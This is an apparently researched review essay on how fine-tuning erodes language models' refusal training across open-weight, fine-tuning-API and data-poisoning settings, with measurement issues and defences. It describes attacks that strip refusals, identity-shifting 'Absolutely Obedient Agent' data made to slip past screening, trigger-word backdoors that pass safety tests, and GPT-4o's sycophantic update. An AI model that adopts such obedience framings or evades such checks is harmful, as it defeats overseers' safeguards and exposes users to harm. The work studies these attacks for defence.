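# Attacker-controlled and developer-controlled training in experiments on the erosion of AI safety training

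## Three degrees of control over training

Safety erosion is the loss of a language model's trained safety behaviour, usually its refusal of harmful requests, through further training. Researchers have caused it with both openly harmful and harmless training data, on purpose and by accident. Their experiments differ in who controls the training. In the open-weights setting, an attacker has a copy of the model and controls every part of the training. In the fine-tuning API setting, a customer uploads data through a programming interface to a company, which trains the model and hosts the result. In the data-only setting, an outsider can slip some examples into training that the developer designs, runs and tests. A finding from one setting may not hold in another. This matters most for models that developers keep training after release, because much of the evidence on erosion comes from other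 conditions.

### Fine-tuning and safety training

A developer trains a language model in two stages. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts large quantities of text well. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes ChatGPT's post-training as supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and the algorithm makes highly rated responses more likely.

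Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, on far less data than pre-training used. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with the response the model should give. A formula called the loss measures how improbable the model finds that response, and each training step shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead leaves the original weights fixed and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Microsoft uses LoRA in its commercial fine-tuning service because it makes training faster and cheaper, and an attacker with a small budget gets the same saving.

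Safety training is fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reinforcement learning that rewards refusals. The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so training that changes those weights for another purpose can change the refusals too. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, show this effect in a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The model first learned to refuse and was then fine-tuned on a sentiment-classification task with a growing share of harmful examples mixed in. Harmful answers became more frequent as the share grew, but accuracy on the task barely changed, so a customer who checked only whether the model had learned the task would not notice the problem.

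### Measuring the loss of refusals

The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is usually calculated. For each of n requests, the tester collects up to K responses, and a grader marks each response as a success or a failure. The ASR is the number of requests with at least one success, divided by n. Increasing K therefore raises the ASR even when the model hasn't changed. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety tries give a chance of about 60%.

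The choice of grader matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals without any training, but experiments on fine-tuning use the same graders. One attack translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A grader that only searched for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%), while one that followed the StrongREJECT scoring rules counted four (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of one model's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

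StrongREJECT comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who had run into the same emptiness when they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate against GPT-4. Their grader is itself a language model. It decides whether the response is a refusal and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

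score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies in tone but offers nothing specific or convincing. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 2 for conviction scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5. Souly and colleagues compared graders with the median of five human judges on 1,361 responses. On the 0-to-1 scale, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while their own grader overstated it by 0.01. An ASR from a phrase search and a StrongREJECT score therefore measure quite different things, so a comparison between two experiments has to start with which grader each one used.

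Even a good harm score needs to be paired with a capability test, because heavy training can damage a model so badly that it is of little use to an attacker. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the training settings that raised harm scores most. When they did this for full fine-tuning with no other constraint, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 59% to 18%. *TamperBench* therefore counts only attacks that reduce the MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value. This cap is a judgement about what attackers want, since a bigger drop would be tolerable to a prankster who needs only offensive text but not to someone who wants help with laboratory work.

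### The choices in a training run

Whoever sets up a training run first picks the data and the loss, or in reinforcement learning the reward. They then choose the hyperparameters, which are settings that govern how training proceeds. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes the usual ones. The learning rate scales each change to the weights. The batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each change. An epoch is one full pass through the data. A dataset of 1,000 examples, with a batch size of 10 and three epochs, gives 300 training steps.

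These settings can greatly affect how much fine-tuning erodes safety. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned three safety-trained models on seven ordinary tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate made the rise in ASR substantially larger in all three models and on most of the tasks. It also tended to give better accuracy on the task, so a customer with no bad intentions has a reason to choose it. Huang and colleagues found that harmless data left their model's harmfulness almost unchanged, but they trained at 0.00001, a rate they had picked partly because it did little damage. The two findings are compatible given the different learning rates. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports similar sensitivity for harmless examples that the researchers had selected for the damage they do. Harmfulness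 rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005 and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20.

Rehearsal, also called replay, means mixing safety examples into later training so that the model keeps its safe behaviour. Its effect varies, so knowing that a developer used it is not enough to predict the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in random samples from three public safety datasets, safety improved a lot, improved a little or got slightly worse, depending on the model and the task. To address this, they selected requests for which the model's own answer was furthest from the safe one. When safety examples made up 1% of the data, Llama 3 8B had an average ASR across the seven tasks of 13.7% with this selection, compared with 59.2% with the same number of random examples.

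Three more choices come after the training steps. Training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at intermediate points, and somebody decides which copy to use. A release gate is a test that the new model must pass before it replaces the one in use or goes into service for the first time. Whoever serves the model can also roll it back to an earlier version if problems appear later.

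### Who makes each choice

Surveys divide attackers along roughly these lines. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati and colleagues (2024) separate attackers who have the model itself, and can change its architecture, loss and training, from those who can only fine-tune it through the defender's API. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list four kinds of access: planting training data, reading and changing weights, uploading data to a fine-tuning service, and publishing a poisoned LoRA add-on for others to download. They warn that studies that assume different kinds of access are often not comparable. The table adds ordinary developer training, with no attacker, as a baseline.

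| Choice | Open weights | Fine-tuning API | Data-only | Developer, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Attacker | Customer, subject to the provider's screening | Developer, with a share from the attacker | Developer |
| Loss or reward | Attacker | Provider; in some services the customer supplies the grader | Developer | Developer |
| Learning rate, batch size, steps | Attacker | Customer, within the provider's options | Developer | Developer |
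| All weights or LoRA | Attacker | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Rehearsal | Attacker, who has no reason to use it | Provider or customer | Developer | Developer |
| Checkpoint | Attacker | Customer, from those the provider saves | Developer | Developer |
| Release gate | None | Provider | Developer | Developer |
| Rollback | None | Provider can withdraw the model | Developer | Developer |
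| Who receives the result | Attacker, and anyone the attacker passes it to | Customer and the customer's users | Every user | Every user |

The last two columns differ in a single row because an attacker who can only supply data changes nothing else about the training. The rest follows the developer's ordinary procedure.

The API column is the hardest to define, because providers give customers different degrees of control and the research literature makes its own assumptions. Huang and colleagues assume that customers control only their data. OpenAI also lets customers set the number of epochs, the batch size and a multiplier on the learning rate, or leave all of these to OpenAI. For training on pairs of better and worse responses, OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* also lists a setting called beta, the weight of a penalty on moving away from the starting model, so lowering it lets the model move further.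 With OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer writes the grader that scores the model's answers, and so controls part of the training objective.

According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each finished model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm and instructions for illicit acts, and blocks deployment if too many responses in any category fail. Customers may choose among the checkpoints from the last three epochs. Microsoft screens the training data and tests the tuned model. This setting is becoming less available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from any customer from 6 January 2027, although models already tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base models.

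The significance of a given harm score depends on who receives the altered model, which is shown in the bottom row of the table. An attacker who strips the refusals from a downloaded model, or a customer who does it through an API, gets a private copy, and everyone else goes on using the original. In the data-only setting, the developer ships the altered model to all its users, so even a small loss of refusals affects a great many conversations. Private copies can also be shared. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, note that "uncensored" versions of many open models are publicly available. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) describes how someone could alter a model and redistribute it under the original name from a website that looks genuine. A user could detect the swap by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with the original's,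 but many users never do. These copies still reach only people who download the altered file, whereas users of a service in the data-only setting receive the altered model without downloading anything.

### Carrying a result from one setting to another

A little notation shows when a result carries over. Call one complete way of training a given model a run r, and let H(r) be the harm score of the model that comes out. Let S be the set of runs that an attacker in some setting can bring about. The worst that this attacker can do is

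W(S) = the maximum of H(r) over all runs r in S

To meet the capability test, S includes only runs that leave the model useful, for instance those that lower its MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth. Hossain and colleagues estimate this quantity for open-weight models by taking the highest harm score across their attacks and hyperparameters among runs within that limit.

Suppose every run in a set A is also in a larger set B. The worst run in A is then also in B, so W(A) can be no larger than W(B). A successful attack found in A therefore also works in B, where the attacker has more control. Proving resistance in B, meaning that no run in B reaches a harmful score, also proves it in A, where the attacker has less control. The converses need not hold, because an attack found in B may require runs that are not in A, and a defence that withstands every run in A may fail against other runs in B.

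The numbers below are invented for illustration. They are harm scores from 0 to 1 for one model after training at three learning rates on two mixes of data.

| Learning rate | Harmless data only | Same data with 10% harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Middle | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The weight holder can choose any cell in the table and so can reach 0.80. If the fine-tuning service permits only the low and middle rates, its customer can reach 0.55 when screening misses the harmful examples. When screening catches them, the customer can't use the right-hand column and can reach only 0.10. A data supplier can't change the developer's low rate, so supplying harmful data can only raise the value from 0.02 to 0.12. With no attacker, users receive the model at 0.02.

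Suppose the only published experiment is the weight holder's, and it reports 0.80. A reader could not infer the values in the low row, which could be 0.01 or 0.79 without changing the maximum. If the experiment had instead shown a hardened model staying below 0.05 in all six cells, it would have shown that the model also stays below 0.05 for the customer and the data supplier. The capability test can also remove differences between settings. If the high learning rate leaves the model unable to answer simple questions, neither cell in that row counts, and the weight holder reaches only 0.55, the same as the customer.

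The same reasoning applies to Huang and colleagues' assumption that customers choose only the data, because OpenAI also lets them raise the learning rate. A defence that works under that assumption covers only some of the training runs possible on OpenAI's service, so its success does not show that it would work for all of them.

### Where the argument fails

A finding of resistance carries over to attacker-controlled training only if it holds for every run the attacker could choose, and nobody can test them all. In their main comparison, Hossain and colleagues gave their search 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model. OpenAI also tested only a small part of the range, even though it had its own training system. The company attacked its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing it in 2025. Wallace and colleagues describe the imagined adversary as technically expert and able to collect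 specialised data, with a computing budget in the millions of dollars but no means to build such a model from scratch. Rewarding answers to unsafe prompts brought refusals close to 0% while preserving capability, which is enough to show that an attacker could remove the refusals. To test how dangerous the model's skills could become, the team relied mainly on further reinforcement learning and only briefly tried supervised fine-tuning for hacking tasks, so its result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accordingly sets a modest standard, a "reasonable range" of feasible modifications. Comparisons of the same defences under strong and weakened attackers show how much the results depend on the range tested.

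Rosati and colleagues define resistance by how much training a model can withstand. Strong resistance means that no amount of training makes the model harmful. Weak resistance means that doing so takes at least some number of steps, ideally more than the attacker can afford. Most claims that an experiment could support concern weak resistance, which is hard to apply to a developer. An attacker may run out of money after some thousands of steps, but a developer with far more computing power that updates its model all year may pass that number without noticing or meaning any harm. The data supplier has less control than the weight holder, but its data may be used in a longer run than any weight holder in an experiment could pay for.

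So the settings do not nest as neatly as the table of choices suggests. A weight holder could in principle repeat anything a developer does, but would need the developer's private data, stream of user feedback and machines. The data-only setting is not always contained in the API setting either, since a developer may use a learning rate or a reward that no fine-tuning service offers. Partly protected models also complicate the top of the order. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a release in which the provider freezes or encrypts a small safety-critical part of the weights and leaves the rest open. The attacker chooses the data and the training method but, by assumption, does not remove or retrain the protected part, because that would cost much more than ordinary fine-tuning. Any resistance found under this assumption may not hold against an attacker who accepts the extra cost and so has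 a larger set of training runs to choose from. The argument also compares runs that start from the same model. Hossain and colleagues ran most of their tests on models with at most 8 billion weights, so applying their numbers to a large commercial model requires a separate assumption about scale.

The developer's own precautions change the procedure. Rehearsal replaces the low row of the invented table with one whose scores depend on which safety examples the developer picked. A weight holder could reproduce that row but has no motive to, so experiments with hostile weight holders leave it blank. A release gate adds a decision after training. If the developer in the example rejects any model that scores above 0.10, the supplier's mix at 0.12 never ships and users keep the old version. The supplier then has to aim for the worst mix that still passes. That may mean using fewer harmful examples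 or planting a backdoor, which Li and colleagues define as behaviour that appears only when a prompt meets a condition the attacker has chosen, with normal behaviour otherwise. A gate that never tests the condition will pass the model, and the harm score will also miss the backdoor unless the tester knows which condition to test.

Gates can also miss faults that nobody planted. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI had made several changes to the training, including adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model did well in automated tests, and the small group of trial users liked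 it. A few expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update. It began a full rollback on 28 April, which took about a day. No attacker was involved, and the problem was not a drop in refusals of harmful requests, so neither an ASR nor a StrongREJECT score would have been the right measure for catching it.

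## The 2023 refusal-removal experiments and their retuned rerun

Much of the later work on safety erosion starts from the experiments that Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They downloaded Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 7 billion weights, and trained it themselves. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then used in the free version of ChatGPT, by uploading data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the only setting they could change was the number of epochs. To cover both cases, they assumed an attacker who designs the data but uses the training method the vendor recommends or requires. They therefore used little of the control that access to Llama's weights gave them, and their Llama results are better evidence of what bad data can do under ordinary training than of the worst that someone with the weights could do.

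The test consisted of 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded every response from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the model fully did what the user asked. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses graded 5. It is stricter than most attack success rates (ASRs) because it excludes responses graded 4, which contain prohibited material but only partly serve the user's purpose.

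### Harmful, identity-shifting and harmless data

The simplest attack used 10, 50 or 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers, drawn from a dataset of attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour. The researchers trained for five epochs, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 10 for Llama. With ten examples, this meant updating Llama's weights five times, which raised its harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50.0%. Ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, for less than $0.20. None of the test instructions appeared in the training data, so the models had generalised from a few bad answers to other harmful requests.

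OpenAI already screened training data at the time, but even the set of 100 harmful examples passed. GPT-4, acting as grader, gave each example in that set a harmfulness score of 5, so a provider could have caught this attack with existing tools.

To get past better screening, the team wrote ten conversations that contain nothing harmful and rename the model AOA, for Absolutely Obedient Agent. In half of them the model promises to follow every instruction, and in the other half it announces its obedience in a fixed phrase and then carries out harmless instructions, such as explaining gravity. Neither GPT-4 nor any of the moderation tools flagged any of the examples. During testing, the prompt again called the model AOA and told it to obey. Before training, neither model gave any response graded 5 under this prompt. After five epochs, 72.1% of Llama's responses were graded 5. For GPT-3.5 Turbo,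 the attack's success depended on the number of epochs, the only setting that OpenAI let customers choose. The model's share of such responses was 7.3% after three epochs, 49.1% after five and 87.3% after ten.

The harmless data came from public datasets. Alpaca contains about 50,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and Dolly contains about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to answer questions about images. The team deleted refusals and other safety-related examples from Alpaca and Dolly, then trained Llama for one epoch with the officially recommended learning rate of 0.00002 and batch size of 128.

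| Training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmfulness rate | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 0.3% → 50.0% | 1.8% → 88.8% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 0.3% → 80.0% | 1.8% → 91.8% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 68.2% | 0% → 87.3% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 0.3% → 16.1% | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 0.6% → 12.1% | 4.5% → 23.9% |
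| LLaVA-Instruct, 1 epoch | 0% → 18.8% | Not applicable |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation), which the team used for both training and testing.

The attacked models remained useful. On MT-Bench, where a language model rates answers to general questions from 1 to 10, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 8.00 to 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples. Training on the Alpaca dataset instead lowered the score to 6.68.

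Qi and colleagues also tested two precautions a provider could take. The first was rehearsal. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. For fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset, 500 safety examples reduced the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and doubling their number did not reduce it further. The second precaution was a safety test after training, which the team defeated with a backdoor. They appended three nonsense words to each harmful instruction in the training data and mixed in 100 ordinary refusals. The resulting model's harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the normal test but 63.3% when the same three words followed each instruction.

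### The comparison with open models

In January 2024 the same seven researchers presented their findings to policymakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They concluded that closed models with a fine-tuning API are "much closer to open-access models in risk profile", and that regulators should therefore give less weight to the distinction between open and closed models.

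The evidence for this comes from the GPT-3.5 Turbo half of the experiments, especially the result from ten harmful examples. The identity-shifting data also shows that screening for harmful content would not have been enough. The Llama results concern a model that was already open, and the harmless datasets show that customers can erode safety training by accident, which is a different risk from deliberate misuse.

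The GPT-3.5 Turbo result shows that a customer could remove most refusals under the precautions OpenAI had in place in 2023. A provider can add more precautions, such as mandatory safety examples or a test before the model goes into service, but nobody can impose them on a person who has downloaded the weights. Qi and colleagues make the same point and recommend such measures.

A later experiment suggests that OpenAI did change something. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. On average, the tuned models fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original, though some of their hateful answers were cruder than any the original had produced. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies before each model became available. The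 experiment did not retest the ten-example attack, because its training data was harmless, but it shows that the accidental erosion seen in GPT-3.5 Turbo does not always occur when models are fine-tuned through an API.

### The rerun with gentler settings

The 2023 experiments already contained a hint that accidental erosion depends on how one trains. Qi and colleagues repeated the Alpaca run on Llama with other learning rates and batch sizes and obtained these harmfulness rates:

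| Learning rate | Batch size 16 | Batch size 32 | Batch size 64 | Batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

The higher learning rate roughly doubled the harm at every batch size. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) go much further in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, arguing that erosion from harmless data is largely due to poorly chosen settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and tested it on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, counting a response as safe if it contained any phrase from a list. The attack success rate fell from 15.96% (83 requests) with their default settings to 4.62% (24 requests) with the best settings they found. The score for usefulness on MT-Bench was 4.89 with the best settings and 4.46 with the default. However, they give 3.88 for the same default run elsewhere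 in the paper, so the scores show only that the gentler settings caused no obvious loss of usefulness.

A lower learning rate reduced the attack success rate (ASR). The team tried 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005, and trained for more epochs at the lower rates to check that the model was still learning the task. Larger batches also reduced it, over a range from 16 to 256 examples. Each update averages over the examples in a batch, so the peculiarities of single examples partly cancel out. Larger batches also mean fewer updates. One pass through Dolly takes about 900 at a batch size of 16 and fewer than 60 at 256.

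Gradient accumulation has much the same effect as a larger batch and can be used when a machine's memory can't hold one. The software computes the weight changes for several small batches, combines them and applies them all at once, so ten batches of 16 act like one batch of 160. More accumulation was again associated with a lower ASR at similar usefulness.

The effect of training for more epochs depended on the learning rate. At 0.00005, the attack success rate was high early in training and stayed high. At 0.00002, training for more epochs lowered it from 15.56% to 8.56%.

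Kim and colleagues explain these effects by how far training moves the weights. They describe a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which the model keeps its refusals. When they added random noise to the weights, the model stopped refusing at a noise level that reduced its usefulness only slightly. Across their training runs, ASR tended to be higher when the weights ended up further from the originals. This explanation fits the effects of learning rate and batch size well, but fits the effect of epochs less well. More epochs would normally move the weights further, yet at the lower learning rate they reduced the ASR.

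The retuning overturned less of the original finding than it appears to from the headline numbers. Kim and colleagues set out to use the 2023 settings, but their default was a batch of 8 on each of two processors, whereas Qi and colleagues had used 128 for harmless data. For Llama trained on Alpaca, the 2023 paper reports 5.2% on AdvBench, measured by phrase search. Kim and colleagues' default run on Alpaca gave 18.46%, and their best settings gave 8.08%. The two phrase lists may differ, but it seems that much of the improvement came from undoing the effect of a small default batch. The 16% that Kim and colleagues describe as the earlier finding resembles Qi and colleagues' 16.1% only by coincidence. Qi and colleagues got their figure by training on Alpaca with the large batch and the lower learning rate, then testing on a different set of requests with GPT-4 as the grader. So settings that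 are gentle by Kim and colleagues' standard had already produced substantial erosion on the test graded by GPT-4.

The phrase list is also a weakness because it includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so a response that uses one of them and then gives full instructions would count as safe. The retuned model did less well on other tests. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, it still gave harmful answers to 48.85%, compared with 57.50% for the default run. Kim and colleagues give no figure for Llama before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the harmful behaviour came from fine-tuning.

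The choice of data mattered at least as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues trained the same model on ORCA, a Microsoft dataset of questions with detailed explanations. The ASR was 0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19%, a single request, with 50,000, and the model was at least as useful as when trained on a similar amount of data from Dolly or Alpaca. ORCA resembled a safety dataset more than the others did, but the similarity was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider too low to explain the result. Qi and colleagues had removed refusals from Alpaca and Dolly, but Kim and colleagues don't mention doing so for ORCA, so any refusals left in it may have served as accidental rehearsal.

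Fraser and colleagues offer another possible explanation. They kept the questions in Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones the model had written before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers eroded safety far less than fine-tuning it on the original ones, which suggests that the damage comes from pulling the model towards an unfamiliar way of answering. Developers have a lot of influence over this because they choose whose answers the model learns from.

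### Averaging the weights

Searching for good settings takes many training runs, so Kim and colleagues propose a method that works with fixed settings. It keeps a running average of the weights during training, called an exponential moving average. Let θ(t) be the weights after training step t, and let A(t) be the average at that point, with A(0) equal to the original model's weights. Then

A(t) = η × A(t − 1) + (1 − η) × θ(t)

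where η, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets how much of the old average survives each step. Suppose η is 0.25 and a particular weight starts at 0.500. If the first training step moves it to 0.540, the average becomes 0.25 × 0.500 + 0.75 × 0.540 = 0.530. The averaged model has moved three quarters of the way.

On Dolly, this gave an ASR of 2.7% without any safety data. The table compares it with the other methods the team tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat. A-GEM, a method from continual learning research, alters any training step that would make the model worse on a stored set of examples, here safety examples.

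| Method | Uses safety data | Dolly: usefulness | Dolly: ASR | Alpaca: usefulness | Alpaca: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | No | 4.46 | 15.96% | 4.98 | 18.46% |
| Best settings found | No | 4.89 | 4.62% | 4.67 | 8.08% |
| Rehearsal | Yes | 4.30 | 4.81% | 4.97 | 9.81% |
| A-GEM | Yes | 3.81 | 0.58% | 4.16 | 2.31% |
| Weight averaging | No | 4.33 | 2.70% | 5.38 | 3.08% |

The ASR depended on the amount of averaging. It was 10.19% with η at 0.01 and zero with η at 0.4, but usefulness dropped to 3.29 at the higher setting. Averaging only at every fifth step left the ASR at 12.12%.

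Kim and colleagues believe that the average works by preserving the original model's knowledge of safety, but the formula makes that hard to accept. The original weights' share in the average shrinks by a factor of η at every step. With η at 0.25, it is below 0.1% after five steps, and an epoch on Dolly has hundreds of steps. By then the average is almost entirely a blend of the last few training steps. If the software instead feeds the average back into training after each step, every step becomes a quarter shorter, much as if the learning rate were lowered from 0.00002 to 0.000015. Neither version seems strong enough to explain a drop from 15.96% to 2.7%. The paper also gives two different values for η, 0.1 in the description of the set-up and 0.25 beside the 2.7% result. The measurements may well be correct, but a developer would need to test the method on its own model before using it.

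### Disagreement between studies

Other experiments support the broad claim that settings matter, but their results conflict on nearly every specific, most clearly on the number of epochs. Qi and colleagues saw harmfulness decline slightly between one epoch and five, while Fraser and colleagues point out that another team saw it rise. Fraser and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Dolly and Alpaca with fairly gentle settings (LoRA, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64). Harmfulness rose substantially in every case, and with further epochs it either kept rising or stayed at the higher level.

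They also repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Kim and colleagues report single figures without a spread. Their 4.62% and 2.7% differ by ten requests in 520, which could easily be chance. The fall from 15.96% to 4.62% is more reliable because it recurred in other models. Retuning lowered the rate from 63.46% to 13.27% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 18.27% in the similarly sized Phi-3. The starting model also matters a lot, since Qwen lost four times as many refusals as Llama under the same default settings.

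Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, from the same group at Canada's National Research Council, argue in a follow-up paper, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), that researchers should choose settings by accuracy on the task, as practitioners do. They used LoRA to train four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two epochs and then fell. By the last epoch, which usually had the best accuracy, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before training, and only the smallest model was less safe on average. An experimenter who stopped after one epoch would have reported more erosion than a practitioner would see in the finished model.

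Some of the apparent harm came from grading errors. After training on multiple-choice questions, one model answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automated grader marked many of those answers as unsafe.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most pessimistic result. Training on only 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of models from near zero to as much as 85.7%. Random examples did about as much damage as ones chosen for their conflict with safety training. By contrast, *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* reports that 100 random examples from Alpaca or Dolly left the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-Chat practically unchanged, at 1.13 and 1.21 on a 1-to-5 scale, compared with 1.18 before. Both papers used the same 330 test requests, so the difference in results probably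 comes from the models, their safety training or the settings.

Guo and colleagues also tested two ways of keeping changes to the model small, LoRA and a training method that favors weights where small changes have less effect. Both reduced the early damage, but they protected less as the amount of data grew. This matters for developers, whose training runs are much larger than 100 examples.

Gentle settings did not always help, even when the training was meant to improve safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models resist jailbreaks by training them on another model's responses. No learning rate in the tested range produced a net improvement. Jailbreak success rates also rose by 0.85 to 8.43 percentage points in three models with 12 to 14 billion weights, so erosion is not confined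 to the very small models used in most of these experiments.

### Harmful data at gentle settings

A developer can therefore do a lot to limit accidental erosion in a single round of training by choosing its settings and, even more, its data carefully, although no recipe has worked for every model. Kim and colleagues never trained on openly harmful data, and their largest model had 7 billion weights, so their experiments do not show that the same care would protect a developer from someone who plants harmful examples.

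The rerun included the ten identity-shifting examples from 2023. The default settings gave an attack success rate of 45.77%, and both the best settings and weight averaging reduced it to zero. But this version of the attack was already weak, since Qi and colleagues had reached 93.9% on the same requests. Ten examples on their own are also easy to defend against, because there is no real task to learn and the developer loses nothing by using settings that barely change the model. In a working pipeline, harmful examples would be mixed with thousands of useful ones, and training strong enough for the model to learn from the useful ones will also teach it something from the harmful ones.

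Huang and colleagues' mix of ordinary and harmful examples comes closer to that situation, and it eroded safety even at a learning rate too low for harmless data to do much damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* describes a subtler attack, which mixes harmless-looking examples, chosen for the damage they do, into 2,000 examples from Dolly. When the chosen examples made up 1% of the data, one epoch at the recommended learning rate of 0.00002 raised harmfulness significantly. Settings still influence how well such an attack works. The effect was much stronger with small batches, and the researchers suggest a lower learning rate as a simple mitigation.

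*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) describes training a model with 3 billion weights on harmful data at four learning rates, from 0.0002 down to 0.0000002. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed low at all of them. Every run also used a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that holds the model back from unsafe changes. The stable result across a thousandfold range of learning rates suggests that the regulariser provided the protection. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a developer's ordinary settings, which have no such term, can stop an attack. Someone who supplies data can also look for examples that still work at the learning rate the developer is likely to use.

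## Defences built into released weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't set a low learning rate, mix in safety examples or add a regulariser when someone else trains the model, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen methods of building in protection and tests six of them against an attacker who simply keeps training the model.

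Longer training is one of the easiest improvements an attacker can make. Someone who has the hardware, code and data for 100 steps can usually run 1,000. The developer could spend longer on its defence too, but it has to release the model at some point, and the attacker decides how long to train after that.

### Blocking harmful learning or making it destructive

An attacker wants a model that answers harmful requests and is still useful. Twelve of the fifteen defences are meant to stop the model from learning harmful answers, an approach Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. With the other three, which use self-destruction, the model may still learn harmful answers, but the defences are meant to make that training ruin its general ability, so that the attacker's model is no longer useful.

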